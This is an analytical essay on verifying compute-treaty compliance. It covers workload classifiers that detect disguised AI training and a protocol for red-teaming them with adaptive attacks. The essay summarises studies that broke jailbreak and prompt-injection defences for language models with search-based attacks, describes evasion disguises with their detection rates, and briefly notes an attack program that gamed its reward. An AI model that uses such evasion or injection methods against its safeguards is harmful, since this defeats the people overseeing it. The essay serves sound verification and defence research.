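A verifier can avoid relying on secrecy by using a test whose limits come from physics. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* assumes that the inspected party controls everything except the meter, including its chips' clock speeds and number formats. It then calculates β, the largest hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, β was 1.16 in measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. β can exceed one because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work. The calculation remains valid when published in full,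 but power readings alone rule out very little. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, β falls to 0.059 in the most restricted case. But this requires access to the declared model and its inputs, which states hoped a classifier would let them keep private.

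## How to red-team a classifier with adaptive attacks

To test a classifier against a state that tries to cheat, a verifier has to hire people to play the state's part. An adaptive adversary studies the classifier and changes its own behaviour to defeat it. Machine-learning researchers call a test against such an adversary an adaptive evaluation. They have run these tests for nearly a decade, first on image classifiers and later on language models, and have broken many defences that had passed their designers' own tests.

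### Defences that passed their designers' tests

An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog too slightly for a person to notice, yet cause a classifier that had recognised the dog to label it a truck. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against such adversarial examples. They score a defence by the share of altered images it still labels correctly, given a stated limit on how much the attacker may change each image.

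*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of them. The researchers broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

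Almost no designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and greatly reduced the accuracy of every one. In the most extreme case, accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0.16%. Their attacks used no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

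The same pattern appeared with language models. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer forbids, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, a filter that was one of the more resistant defences. Earlier that year, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had reported that adaptive attacks broke all eight defences tested.

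The attackers chose which defences to attack, so these numbers do not measure how often defences fail in general. Athalye and colleagues came closest to a fair sample. They examined the defences in all nine accepted papers of one kind from one conference, and seven failed at least in part.

### Why the original tests missed the weaknesses

Many designers tested their defences against a fixed set of attacks. Stock attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two language-model defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues instead used a search program that rewrote each attack in response to the model's replies, and the success rate rose above 95% for both. Testing a classifier on a fixed set of disguised training runs has the same flaw, because it measures how well the classifier catches old disguises and a state can invent new ones.

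Other designers used an attack that could adapt but was too weak. The usual attack on an image classifier uses the gradient. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error most, and repeats. Some defences disrupt this calculation without removing the classifier's weakness. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so a tiny change usually has no effect and the gradient carries no information. Its designers' attack left accuracy at 50%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence resized each image at random. Its designers dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out by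 averaging over the random choices, and accuracy again fell to zero.

Both of the leading published workload classifiers are random forests. A forest's score jumps when a feature crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A red team that tried only gradient attacks would fail and learn nothing about the classifier. The team needs attacks that work from the classifier's scores or labels, like those Tramèr and colleagues used against several defences.

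Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing because of its own flaws. One is that it succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit on how much it may change the input. An easy equivalent test for workload classifiers is to let the red team slow training by 99%. The chip then does almost nothing but permitted inference, so the red team should nearly always evade the classifier. If it doesn't, it has a bug to fix before its failures can count as evidence that the classifier works.

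Designers also aimed capable attacks at the wrong target. Tramèr and colleagues found that many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One defence based its verdict on four quantities, and its designers' attack tried to fool all of them at once. Only one had much influence on the verdict, and attacking that one was most of what it took to fool the defence. Another defence flagged images whose internal scores reacted unusually to random noise. Tramèr and colleagues altered an attack image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image, which cut the defence's accuracy to 17%, and to zero once they accounted for the randomness. This method closely resembles the mimicry attack on intrusion detectors.

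Training a defence on known attacks also misled designers. MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of a benchmark's stock attacks but 96% of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues' search program found. Training on weak attacks can even do harm. Thermometer encoding's designers reported 80% accuracy for a version they trained on their own attacks, but it scored 30% against the stronger attack, worse than a classifier trained on attacks without the encoding.

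### What has held up better

One kind of training on attacks, adversarial training, has withstood adaptive attacks. At every step, the developer attacks the current version of the classifier with an optimiser strong enough to find its errors, then trains on the results. On a standard set of small images, the best-known version still labelled 47% of altered images correctly against everything that Athalye and colleagues tried, while an undefended classifier scores close to zero. It was one of only two defences out of nine whose claimed robustness they could not reduce. But 47% is still low, and other researchers had found that the method was hard to apply to large image sets and gave limited protection against kinds of change that the training had not included.

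So far, the hardening that researchers have done on workload classifiers is closer to the weaker kind. Gargiulo and Kulp retrained their classifier on a fixed collection of disguised runs. Rahman and Tajdari went through five rounds of attack and retraining, which is a very slow version of the adversarial-training loop. A verifier could automate the loop, since 10,000 disguised runs of the length they used would take only about 830 chip-hours. The classifier would still become resistant only to the kinds of disguise that the automated search could produce.

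A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label. Athalye and colleagues left two such defences out of their study, so its results are not evidence for or against them. An attacker can still succeed with changes the proof doesn't cover, and for images the proof usually covers only small ones. A state that disguises training has no reason to keep its changes small. Like the malware author Carlini and colleagues describe, who only has to keep the program's harmful behaviour intact, it can change anything else. A useful certificate for a workload classifier would have to cover every way of running the chips that still trains the model, and neither of the published classifiers has one. The nearest equivalent is the bound β on hidden computing, which rules out little when the verifier has only power readings.

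### A protocol for workload classifiers

A red team should begin by writing down the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues, who use these three categories, argue that without such a description nobody can disprove a claim of robustness. For a workload classifier, the goal might be to finish a training run of a given size within six months without raising an alarm. The knowledge should include the classifier's internals, for the same reasons that white-box access is the baseline under a treaty. The capabilities should include control of all the software on the machines. Rahman and Tajdari wrote their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and they note that an adversary who writes custom code for the chip might do better. A state could hire people to write such code.

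The description should also give the red team's budget in chip-hours, working time and number of attempts. Designers of defences for AI agents have begun to publish such figures. *RATION* (2026), which presents a system that controls what an agent may do, gave its attacker a description of the defence and up to 200 runs of the agent for each task. A verifier should allow its red team more than that. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence gives no real security if a cluster of chips can defeat it in a day, and Rahman and Tajdari's whole study used about 117 chip-hours. Since no red team can match a state's budget, it should also report how its success grew with effort. Nasr and colleagues' search program could make 800 attempts on each task but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Levelling off like this is some evidence that a larger budget for the same method would add little, whereas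 success that is still rising suggests that a state could do better. Security certifiers grade attacks in a similar way, by the time, skill and equipment they need.

Builders should attack their own classifier first, because they know where its weak points are, but then people who didn't build it should attack it too. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, even though nearly all the designers had made an honest attempt to break their own. Both published workload classifiers have so far been attacked only by their own developers, and Rahman and Tajdari have invited others to attack theirs.

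A red team can recruit outsiders through a contest. Nasr and colleagues ran one with over 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. The entrants collectively succeeded on all 29 tasks that they and the search program both attempted, and the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the humans because hundreds of people tried and the program ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 tasks, one did better than the program, with 75%, and two did worse. A red team should therefore use both human attackers and a search program. Entrants earned more for shorter attacks, so they kept refining attacks that already worked. A contest on workload classifiers could similarly pay for the disguise that gives up the least throughput.

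AI agents may soon do part of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on attacking 51 implementations of published image defences, and the best agent succeeded against 21%. That was in March 2025, and current agents would probably do better. One agent broke 75% of a set of simplified teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones, which is a reason to test the classifier that inspectors will install rather than a simplified copy.

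Each disguised run has to train a working model, because otherwise the red team can fool the classifier by training badly or hardly at all. Automated attackers easily find shortcuts like this. When Nasr and colleagues rewarded a program for making a model more likely to produce a certain phrase, the program learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score without testing the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

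For training runs, the check is to compare the finished model with one from an undisguised run. This also gives a better measure of the evasion penalty. Gargiulo and Kulp counted the training text processed per second and compared it with a full fine-tune of the same model (further training that updates all its weights). This is a sound start, but it doesn't measure how much the model learns from the text. Suppose a disguise keeps 70% of the normal speed but needs 1.5 times as much text to reach the same quality. The penalty is 30% measured by speed, but about 53% (1 − 0.7/1.5) measured by the time needed to produce an equally good model. The strategy they found hardest to detect used LoRA, which trains a small add-on without changing the model's own weights. That might be enough for a state adapting an existing model, but not for one building a new model from scratch.

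The verifier should fix the false-alarm rate before the attack begins, because otherwise a classifier could pass the red-team test simply by raising more alarms. Similar problems are common among defences for language models. The strongest model in Nasr and colleagues' tests completed 74% of its legitimate tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. *APEX* (2026) compares its own defence for AI agents with a rival product. The rival let fewer adaptive attacks through, largely because it had begun to refuse legitimate work as well.

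A subtler error is to set a threshold and count false alarms on the same recordings. To catch diluted LoRA, Gargiulo and Kulp added a "rescue rule" that looks for the brief dip in power during the weight update. They set its threshold at the lowest value that relabelled none of their recordings of permitted work, so the rule could not add a false alarm on those recordings. They noticed the problem and repeated the calculation, setting the threshold on some recordings and counting false alarms on the rest. The rule then raised the false-alarm rate by about 2.5 percentage points in one setting. A verifier should set the threshold on recordings of permitted work that were not used to build the classifier, and then keep it fixed.

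The attacker should move last. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, and if the defence changes, the attacker has to start again. Neither published study ended with an attack on its final classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rescue rule after seeing the attack it catches, and tested no disguise that takes the rule into account. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, evaders with access to the internals of the fourth-round classifier pushed its detection rate as low as 6%. The published range of 43% to 87% comes from a version retrained after that, which no evader studied.

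The held-out-strategy test that both studies used is still valuable because it estimates how well a classifier would do against a disguise its builders had not thought of. But it is easier than a test against an adaptive adversary, because the held-out disguises were not designed to beat the classifier. A verifier can let the attacker move last by freezing the classifier, giving the red team a copy, and treating any repaired version as a new classifier that needs a new test.

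The result should show worst-case detection against evasion penalty. The figures below are invented.

| Evasion strategy | Evasion penalty | Detection rate | Lowest detection rate at this penalty or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 97% | 97% |
| Q | 35% | 70% | 70% |
| R | 60% | 85% | 70% |
| S | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The relevant figure in the last column is 70% if the verifier believes the state would give up at most 60% of its throughput, and 5% if the verifier believes it would give up 90%. The average detection rate, 64%, doesn't apply to either case.

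A strategy's average slowdown can also hide cases where the slowdown is small. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's strategies, which splits the weight update into small pieces, reduced throughput by 56% on a model with 4 billion weights and by 28% on one with about 20 billion. Athalye and colleagues recommend finding the best attack for each image and then averaging. Red-teamers who apply the same rule to workload classifiers would pair each training job with the disguise that works best for it, as a state would.

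Finally, the red team should publish its failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that designers tested badly partly because earlier papers had shown only the successful attack and not the attempts that led to it. Readers also need to know how many attempts failed before they can judge what it means that no attack succeeded. *APEX* omits one attack from its reported adaptive tests because it did little better than the original attacks, but it discloses the omission and the reason. *RATION* warns that its attacks were tuned only against its own system, so the rival systems might be weaker than they looked.

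An obvious objection is that publishing what works against a treaty classifier helps cheats. Nasr and colleagues published their methods because they thought secrecy would leave people relying on defences that only look robust. Secrecy is also less useful against a state than against a lone criminal, because a state can run its own search for attacks in private. A treaty body could reasonably compromise by publishing the families of disguise, their detection rates, their penalties and the number of attempts, while sharing the working code only with the parties' own testers.

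### What 59 failed attempts can establish

Suppose a red team makes 59 independent attempts and the classifier catches them all. If each attempt has a chance p of evading, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)⁵⁹. With p at 5%, this is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485.

If 59 attempts all fail to evade the classifier, the test bounds the evasion rate below 5% at 95% confidence. A classifier that 5% or more of attempts could evade would produce that result less than 5% of the time. With 58 attempts, the probability could be as high as 5.1%, which just misses the threshold. Bounding the evasion rate below p at the same confidence takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts without an evasion, or roughly 3/p. That is 299 attempts for a 1% bound and 2,995 for a 0.1% bound.

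If one attempt gets through, the red team needs 93 attempts in all to claim the same 5% bound. That bound doesn't matter for a treaty, though, because the state would use the disguise that worked. The sensible response is to rerun that disguise many times to find out whether it succeeded by luck.

Even 59 red-team attempts that all fail are weak evidence that a classifier will stop a state that rehearses in private. If each disguise independently has a 5% chance of evading the classifier, a state that tries 100 has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, the red team would need about 5,840 attempts, all of them unsuccessful.

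The larger limitation is that the bound covers only the kinds of attack in the sample. If all 59 attempts were variations on one strategy, they bound the evasion rate for that strategy only. Random variation is also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker searching for it may find it quickly.

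The sample size for estimating what share of strategies would evade a classifier is the number of strategies tested. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 680 disguised runs, but these covered four strategies, each recorded ten times on each of 17 models, and recordings of the same disguise on the same model are far from independent. Their sample is therefore four. Had the classifier caught all four every time, the 95% upper bound on the share that would evade it would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. For Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families, a perfect record would have given a bound of 14%. Both bounds also assume that the researchers drew their strategies at random from everything a state might try, but they tested the ones they had thought of.

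A verifier can get closer to a fair sample by counting teams instead of runs. If ten teams work separately, each with full access and a serious budget, and all ten fail, the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed is below 26% at 95% confidence. Getting that below 5% would take 59 teams, all failing, and the bound would still apply only to teams as skilled and well funded as the ones the verifier hired.

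## What the adversarial tests of workload classifiers found

The tests published in 2026 are early work when measured against that protocol. In June, Rahman and Tajdari attacked a classifier that reads on-chip telemetry, and in September Gargiulo and Kulp attacked one that reads the current in a chip's power cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to get training past a limit on network traffic (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026). Monfared, Ganji and colleagues studied what a verifier can still measure when it trusts neither the chip nor its host computer (*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, 2026).

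Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". If they are right, classifiers should get steadily harder to beat, and a treaty could rely on them more over time. Their data support the claim in some places and undercut it in others, depending largely on which side moved last.

### Five rounds against on-chip telemetry

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises aimed at the weak points of the current classifier, measured how often it detected them, and rebuilt it. They used nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 trained a model, 352 ran inference, and 185 did other computing such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

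In the first round, the evader changed how busy the chip looked. In the second, the evader cut the memory that training used, slowed the chip's clock, or made training resemble other kinds of computing. In the third, the evader hid training inside inference by mixing weight updates into a larger amount of ordinary model use. In the fourth, the evader combined earlier methods, padded training with idle time, and spread the work over as many as eight chips. In the fifth, the evader could read the internals of the classifier from round four.

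The table gives detection rates for each round. Each range runs from the strategy the classifier caught least often to the one it caught most often, and the held-out figures are averages for each family.

| Round | Disguise | Against the classifier as it stood | After hardening, with the strategy held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uneven or low chip use | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Less memory, imitation of other computing | 20–95% | 80–100% |
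| 3 | Training hidden in inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations, idle padding | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | The same ideas spread over chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Built with the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In every round, the rebuilt classifier caught all the disguises whose recordings it had learned from, but it did not always generalize to new kinds of disguise. In round three, a classifier built only on honest workloads caught 52–60% of the new disguises, while the one hardened in rounds one and two caught 48–57%, so the hardening had not helped. Rahman and Tajdari closed the gap by giving the classifier new features, including how closely power and memory use rise and fall together and the chip's total energy use.

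The held-out-strategy test gave an average detection rate of 95.2% across the 18 families that did not use the classifier's internals, and 92.2% with the two white-box families included. These averages weight every family equally, whether it has one variant or eleven. They also depend on how many weak disguises the researchers happened to include. A classifier trained without disguised workloads caught six of the twenty families at least 91% of the time, and four of those almost always. In the held-out-strategy test, the average for the other fourteen families is 88.8%.

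Five families fell below 90%:

| Family | Held-out detection rate | Needs the classifier's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Diluted LoRA | 42.6% | Yes |
| Low chip use | 59.1% | No |
| Chip use steered by a feedback controller | 80.4% | No |
| Training diluted with inference | 87.3% | No |
| Diluted full fine-tuning | 87.4% | Yes |

Diluted LoRA gets most of the attention because it has the lowest rate and comes from a white-box attack. LoRA changes few parameters, so its updates leave a faint trace, and mixing them into a lot of inference makes the trace fainter. But the 59.1% rate may matter as much. It comes from a first-round disguise that keeps the chip less busy than usual, which any operator could think of without having seen the classifier.

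The 42.6% is an average over three variants, and a state would use the best-hidden one. The classifier caught that variant at most 42.6% of the time, and perhaps much less often.

The white-box disguises exploited the classifier's windows or used a copy of it during training, and the best of them evaded the round-four classifier 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari then added recordings of these attacks and more examples of honest inference by large models to the training data, along with features that track how memory fills up at the start of a run. No evader has studied the resulting classifier.

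The held-out rates probably also overstate how well the classifier would detect new disguises. Holding out a strategy removes its recordings from the training data, but the classifier keeps any features that the researchers invented after studying that strategy. They added the memory features because one disguise reserved memory before it needed it, and the round-three features because training hidden in inference had beaten the previous classifier. The classifier would have no features designed for a disguise that nobody had seen.

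Some of the families are also closely related. Rahman and Tajdari tested four multi-chip disguises, all versions of two single-chip strategies from round three. When they held one out, the classifier still trained on the other three and on the single-chip originals, and it caught the held-out disguise 99.6–100% of the time. A classifier trained without any disguises caught one of the four, which staggers the traffic between chips, only 72% of the time. A stricter test would hold out the whole group, and the result would probably fall between those figures.

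False alarms are harder to assess. Rahman and Tajdari give one rate, 3.1%, for the classifier built on the whole collection. They also write that a classifier built on data from all nine chips is 100% accurate on new, undisguised workloads. Every permitted run in the collection is undisguised, so the two figures can't both describe the same classifier scored in the same way. They may have counted whole runs in one case and windows in the other. Or training on the disguised examples may have made the classifier label some honest inference as training, which would mean that hardening increases false alarms. They report only detection rates for each round, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

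### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided telemetry because the operator could forge it, and instead used a current probe that would belong to the verifier. The probe registers fluctuations in the chip's power draw but not the average, because it does not respond to steady current.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 open models, with between 4 and 21 billion weights, during inference and three kinds of training. They added 25 kinds of non-AI computing and recorded everything ten times, which made 930 honest recordings. The four disguises, run on the same 17 models, added 680. Almost all of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy on honest recordings of unfamiliar models fell only from 97% to 95%. A cheaper probe would probably be good enough, at least for honest workloads.

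Gargiulo and Kulp scored each disguise with three versions of the classifier. The first was trained only on genuine recordings. The second was also trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth. The third was trained on all four disguises but tested on a model that was not in its training data. In the table, the detection ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the 17 models. The evasion penalties come from the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp published them.

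| Disguise | Evasion penalty | Genuine recordings only | Hardened, disguise held out | Hardened, model held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update split into pieces | 28–56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Training diluted with inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with the rescue rule | 34–69% | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

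Splitting the weight update, which seems the obvious way to hide the most recognisable part of training, failed completely, even against a classifier that had not been trained on disguised workloads. Throttling and dilution did slightly better until the classifier was hardened. Three of the four disguises were therefore not much of a challenge, and Gargiulo and Kulp say they did not mean the attacks as a comprehensive test. They also did not test any combination of the four, whereas combinations made up much of Rahman and Tajdari's fourth round.

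Diluted LoRA worked because its weight update fills only about 1% of a five-second recording. The classifier computes its features over the whole recording, so the update barely shifts them. The rescue rule, which checks for the update directly, raised detection of the held-out disguise from 48–88% to 98–100%. In this setting the rule also added about 2.5 percentage points of false alarms, and no one has yet tried to evade the rule.

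Gargiulo and Kulp measured the penalty for diluted LoRA against full fine-tuning, but LoRA without a disguise is generally much faster than full fine-tuning. For a state that would have been content with ordinary LoRA, the penalty is therefore larger than the reported 34–69%. The penalty was smaller for larger models, falling from 69% for a model with 4 billion weights to 34% for one with about 20 billion. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest has a different architecture. If the pattern held, the penalty would be smallest at the model sizes a treaty is most intended to restrict.

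The honest recordings are also limited because the only inference they include is prompt reading, with no text generation. The study therefore could not measure how often the classifier would raise a false alarm when a chatbot writes its answers. The classifier may not generalize well even on prompt reading. The hardened version had learned what inference looks like only from prompt reading, yet it labelled all of Kimpson's prompt reading as training.

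They also made sure that every genuine training recording contained at least one complete weight update. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable time for one training step of a model with 671 billion weights. At that pace, at least half of all five-second recordings would contain no complete update, and in those the classifier would have to recognise training from the forward and backward passes alone.

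Gargiulo and Kulp misquote a figure from Rahman and Tajdari when comparing the two sets of results. They give 98.2% as the telemetry classifier's average accuracy over twenty held-out families, but that is its accuracy on the pooled collection. The held-out average is 92.2%, so the classifier missed 7.8% of unfamiliar disguises, not the 1.8% that their figure implies.

Gargiulo and Kulp also suggest that their faster instrument makes diluted LoRA substantially harder to hide, since their classifier caught more of it from a shorter recording. That may be true, but the two studies' disguises were not equally strong. Rahman and Tajdari's evader had access to the classifier's internals, while Gargiulo and Kulp did not tune their disguise against those of their own classifier. The studies also used different chips, models and amounts of dilution. To settle the question, someone would have to record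 the same disguised runs with both instruments.

### Limits on the network between chips

A verifier can also try to make large training runs impractical, rather than recognise them, by capping the traffic between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart proposed. The cap should not affect copies of a model that only run inference, because they don't share gradients.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference in traffic between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients is 1.34 TB. In training, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model sends and receives that much at every step, so with ten-second steps the traffic averages about 270 GB a second. For inference, they assume 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at two bytes per token. That comes to 1.4 MB a second,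 nearly 190,000 times less than in training.

One test used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a single Ethernet link. Training across both servers moved 2 to 3 GB a second, while answering text questions averaged about 10 KB. Generating one image every two seconds came much closer to the proposed alarm threshold of 1 MB a second, with traffic peaking at about 700 KB, and a busier image service might well cross it. Loading a model onto the chips also crosses the threshold, so a real system would need an exception for that.

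The simulated cheater used DiLoCo, a published method for training with little communication. Each server trained its own copy of a model with 8 billion weights for 500 steps before the servers averaged their results. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the averaging still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, far more than inference ever needed, and these set off the alarm.

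They rightly call this attempt naive, since the servers sent each update as fast as the link allowed, which a state trying to hide would not do. Besides the alarm for speed, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed one for any hour in which traffic exceeds 2 GB. If a state sends its updates just under that limit, at two bytes per weight and counting one direction only, an update for a model with 8 billion weights is 16 GB and takes eight hours to send. For a model with 671 billion weights, it takes 28 days. A state could hide a small training run this way if training tolerates gaps of several hours between updates, but for a very large model it would have to compress its updates drastically or average them about once a month. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't know whether better methods of low-communication training could stay under the limit, and nobody has tested them against it yet.

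The limit also doesn't restrict training within one group of chips, and how much this matters depends on the group's size. DiLoCo needs each group to train a full copy of the model, which takes memory for the gradients and the optimiser's records as well as the weights. A group just large enough to run a model may be too small to train it, and training would then have to send data between groups, under the limit, at every step. In the experiment, each pair of chips could train its model alone, which made cheating easier than it might be with a much larger model.

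The prototype's developers call it "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the inspected party's machines and relies on data from that party's software. It also samples traffic only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts, which would then show up only in the hourly total. A cap enforced in hardware would avoid both problems.

### What a verifier can measure without trusting the chip

Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the operator cannot forge the readings. In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a proposal for a follow-up project, Rahman writes that weaknesses in Nvidia's software and in any operating system running beside the workload could let an evader insert false readings. He plans to test external sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current probe, on six consumer graphics cards. Using consumer cards may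 limit what he can conclude, because classifiers built on a single consumer card often worked poorly on data-centre chips in his earlier study.

Monfared and colleagues assume that anything on site, including the chip's firmware, may give false information. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late.

Three of the puzzles load different parts of the chip. The first is a search for a number that satisfies a condition, as in cryptocurrency mining. The second is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. The third multiplies large matrices, which is most of what AI models do. On an Nvidia T4 chip, the search took 19 seconds on average when the chip was otherwise idle, 33 seconds when a small language model was running at the same time, and 52 seconds with a larger model.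 On an H100, the matrix puzzle slowed from 2.3 seconds to between 3.0 and 4.7, depending on the model.

A single answer to the search puzzle reveals little, because solving it is a matter of luck and the times vary enormously. The researchers found that they follow an exponential distribution. The chance that an idle chip takes longer than the 33-second average of a chip running the small model is therefore

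e^(−33.3/19.0) ≈ 17%.

The verifier has to average many answers, and meanwhile the puzzles take computing power away from permitted work. The chain of calculations gives steadier times but does not reveal the size of the hidden job, since a language model using 12 GB of memory slowed the chain less than one using 2 GB.

The fourth probe tests memory and barely slows the chip. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100 with random data, then at unpredictable moments asks for a calculation that depends on all of it. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for other work, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection, and the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. A 48 GB language model did not fit alongside the data in the chip's 96 GB, and the delay revealed it. Models of 2 GB and 9 GB fit in the remaining 36 GB, so they could run without displacing the data. The probe is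 best suited to chips a state has declared idle, since permitted work would also have to do without the 60 GB.

None of these probes separates training from inference. Monfared and colleagues ran them only beside inference, and they set no alarm thresholds and measured no error rates. They acknowledge that an operator could have an identical chip answer in place of the one under test. This is a serious gap when the inspected party owns thousands of identical chips, and a verifier could close it only by challenging all of them at once. Monfared and colleagues call the probes heuristic indicators rather than proofs. Their study is best read as a list of what a verifier could still measure in the worst case. Such measurements could show that chips are doing undeclared work, but identifying that work would take other evidence.

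### Are defenders structurally favoured?

Rahman and Tajdari argue largely from physics. Training on a given text uses more energy than inference, and training on many chips needs more communication. No disguise can remove either difference without also removing the training. But as the first section argued, the energy law helps only a verifier who knows how much text the chips have processed. The classifier's design weakens the argument further, because the step that separates training from inference uses only the shape and rhythm of the signals.

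There is good reason to rely on rhythm. In a separate test of 286 ways of running models without training them, 101 had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training does, so a static measure of that kind would have wrongly flagged about a third of them as training. But the operator schedules the work, so rhythm is also one of the easiest things for it to change, and the white-box disguises changed it.

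Communication between chips is better evidence for the claim. Rahman and Tajdari's multi-chip disguises were the easiest to catch, and large models can't be trained on one chip. But Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips, all in a single server. None of their four multi-chip strategies used a low-communication method like DiLoCo, which cut traffic between servers a hundredfold in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. The two chips within each of those servers still synchronised constantly, so an on-chip classifier might have caught that run. Neither team has tested this, though it would be easy to do.

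Longer observation also helps the defender. In an hour, a classifier scores 120 windows of 30 seconds. If the 42.6% detection rate for diluted LoRA is a share of windows, and the misses are spread evenly, the classifier would flag about 51 of them, against about 4 for permitted work at a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. A careful verifier would notice that difference. At 6%, the lowest detection rate for a white-box disguise against the round-four classifier, it would flag about 7. Telling 7 from 4 takes many hours of data, and is impossible if the false-alarm rate at a particular site differs a little from the laboratory's. An evader who moves last can apparently get a training run flagged almost as rarely as permitted work.

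Rahman and Tajdari add that the remaining disguises would be uneconomic at the frontier. They did not publish how much throughput their strategies gave up, but we can roughly estimate it for training diluted with inference, where they mixed in 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much inference as training. If each unit of inference is a batch the size of the training batch and takes a third as long to run, the evasion penalty ranges from 40% to 87%. Diluted LoRA was the only one of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises that often escaped a hardened classifier, and the penalties they measured for it imply a run 1.5 to 3.3 times as long as an undisguised one.

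Such a delay would hurt a company in a race, perhaps decisively, but a state might mind it less. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a reply to Rahman and Tajdari, argues that a penalty deters cheats who want to make money but not those with other motives, because "they can pay and they can wait". That seems right about motives, but a state that takes three times as long also gives the verifier three times as many chances to catch it.

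The most serious objection is that Rahman and Tajdari's defender improved in each round after receiving recordings of the new disguise, correctly labelled as training. It received them because the attacker was on the same team. A state with a working disguise will not send the verifier examples, and any run the classifier misses will enter the records as inference. If the verifier retrains on those records, it will teach the classifier that the disguise is permitted work. The defender's improvement therefore depends on someone else, such as a red team, a defector or an inspector inside the building, finding the same disguise independently.

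## Training methods missing from the reference set

A classifier's builders also depend on others for examples of new training methods, including ones not designed as a disguise. A state that wants to avoid detection can disguise a familiar kind of training or use a kind missing from the classifier's reference set.

The reference sets behind the two 2026 classifiers cover a narrow range of training methods, all of which use a backward pass followed by an optimiser update. Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs consist of 180 ordinary supervised runs (in which a model learns from examples with known answers), 224 runs that spread training over several chips, 42 LoRA runs and 421 disguised runs. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the software adds up gradients from several batches before each update.

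A classifier can recognise a new training method if the run resembles something in the reference set or has a property that the builders assume all training shares. Rahman and Tajdari relied on the extra energy of the backward pass and the gradient traffic between chips, while Gargiulo and Kulp relied mainly on the optimiser update. Most developers have trained large models in ways that have these properties, but there are now published exceptions to each.

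### Closed-set and open-set recognition

A closed-set classifier divides all possible feature values among the classes it learned, so even a very strange input gets one of the known labels. The survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) notes that the classifier sometimes assigns such labels with high confidence. For example, a decision tree that labels a workload "training" when the variability of its power draw exceeds some threshold gives the same label just above the threshold and at a hundred times the threshold.

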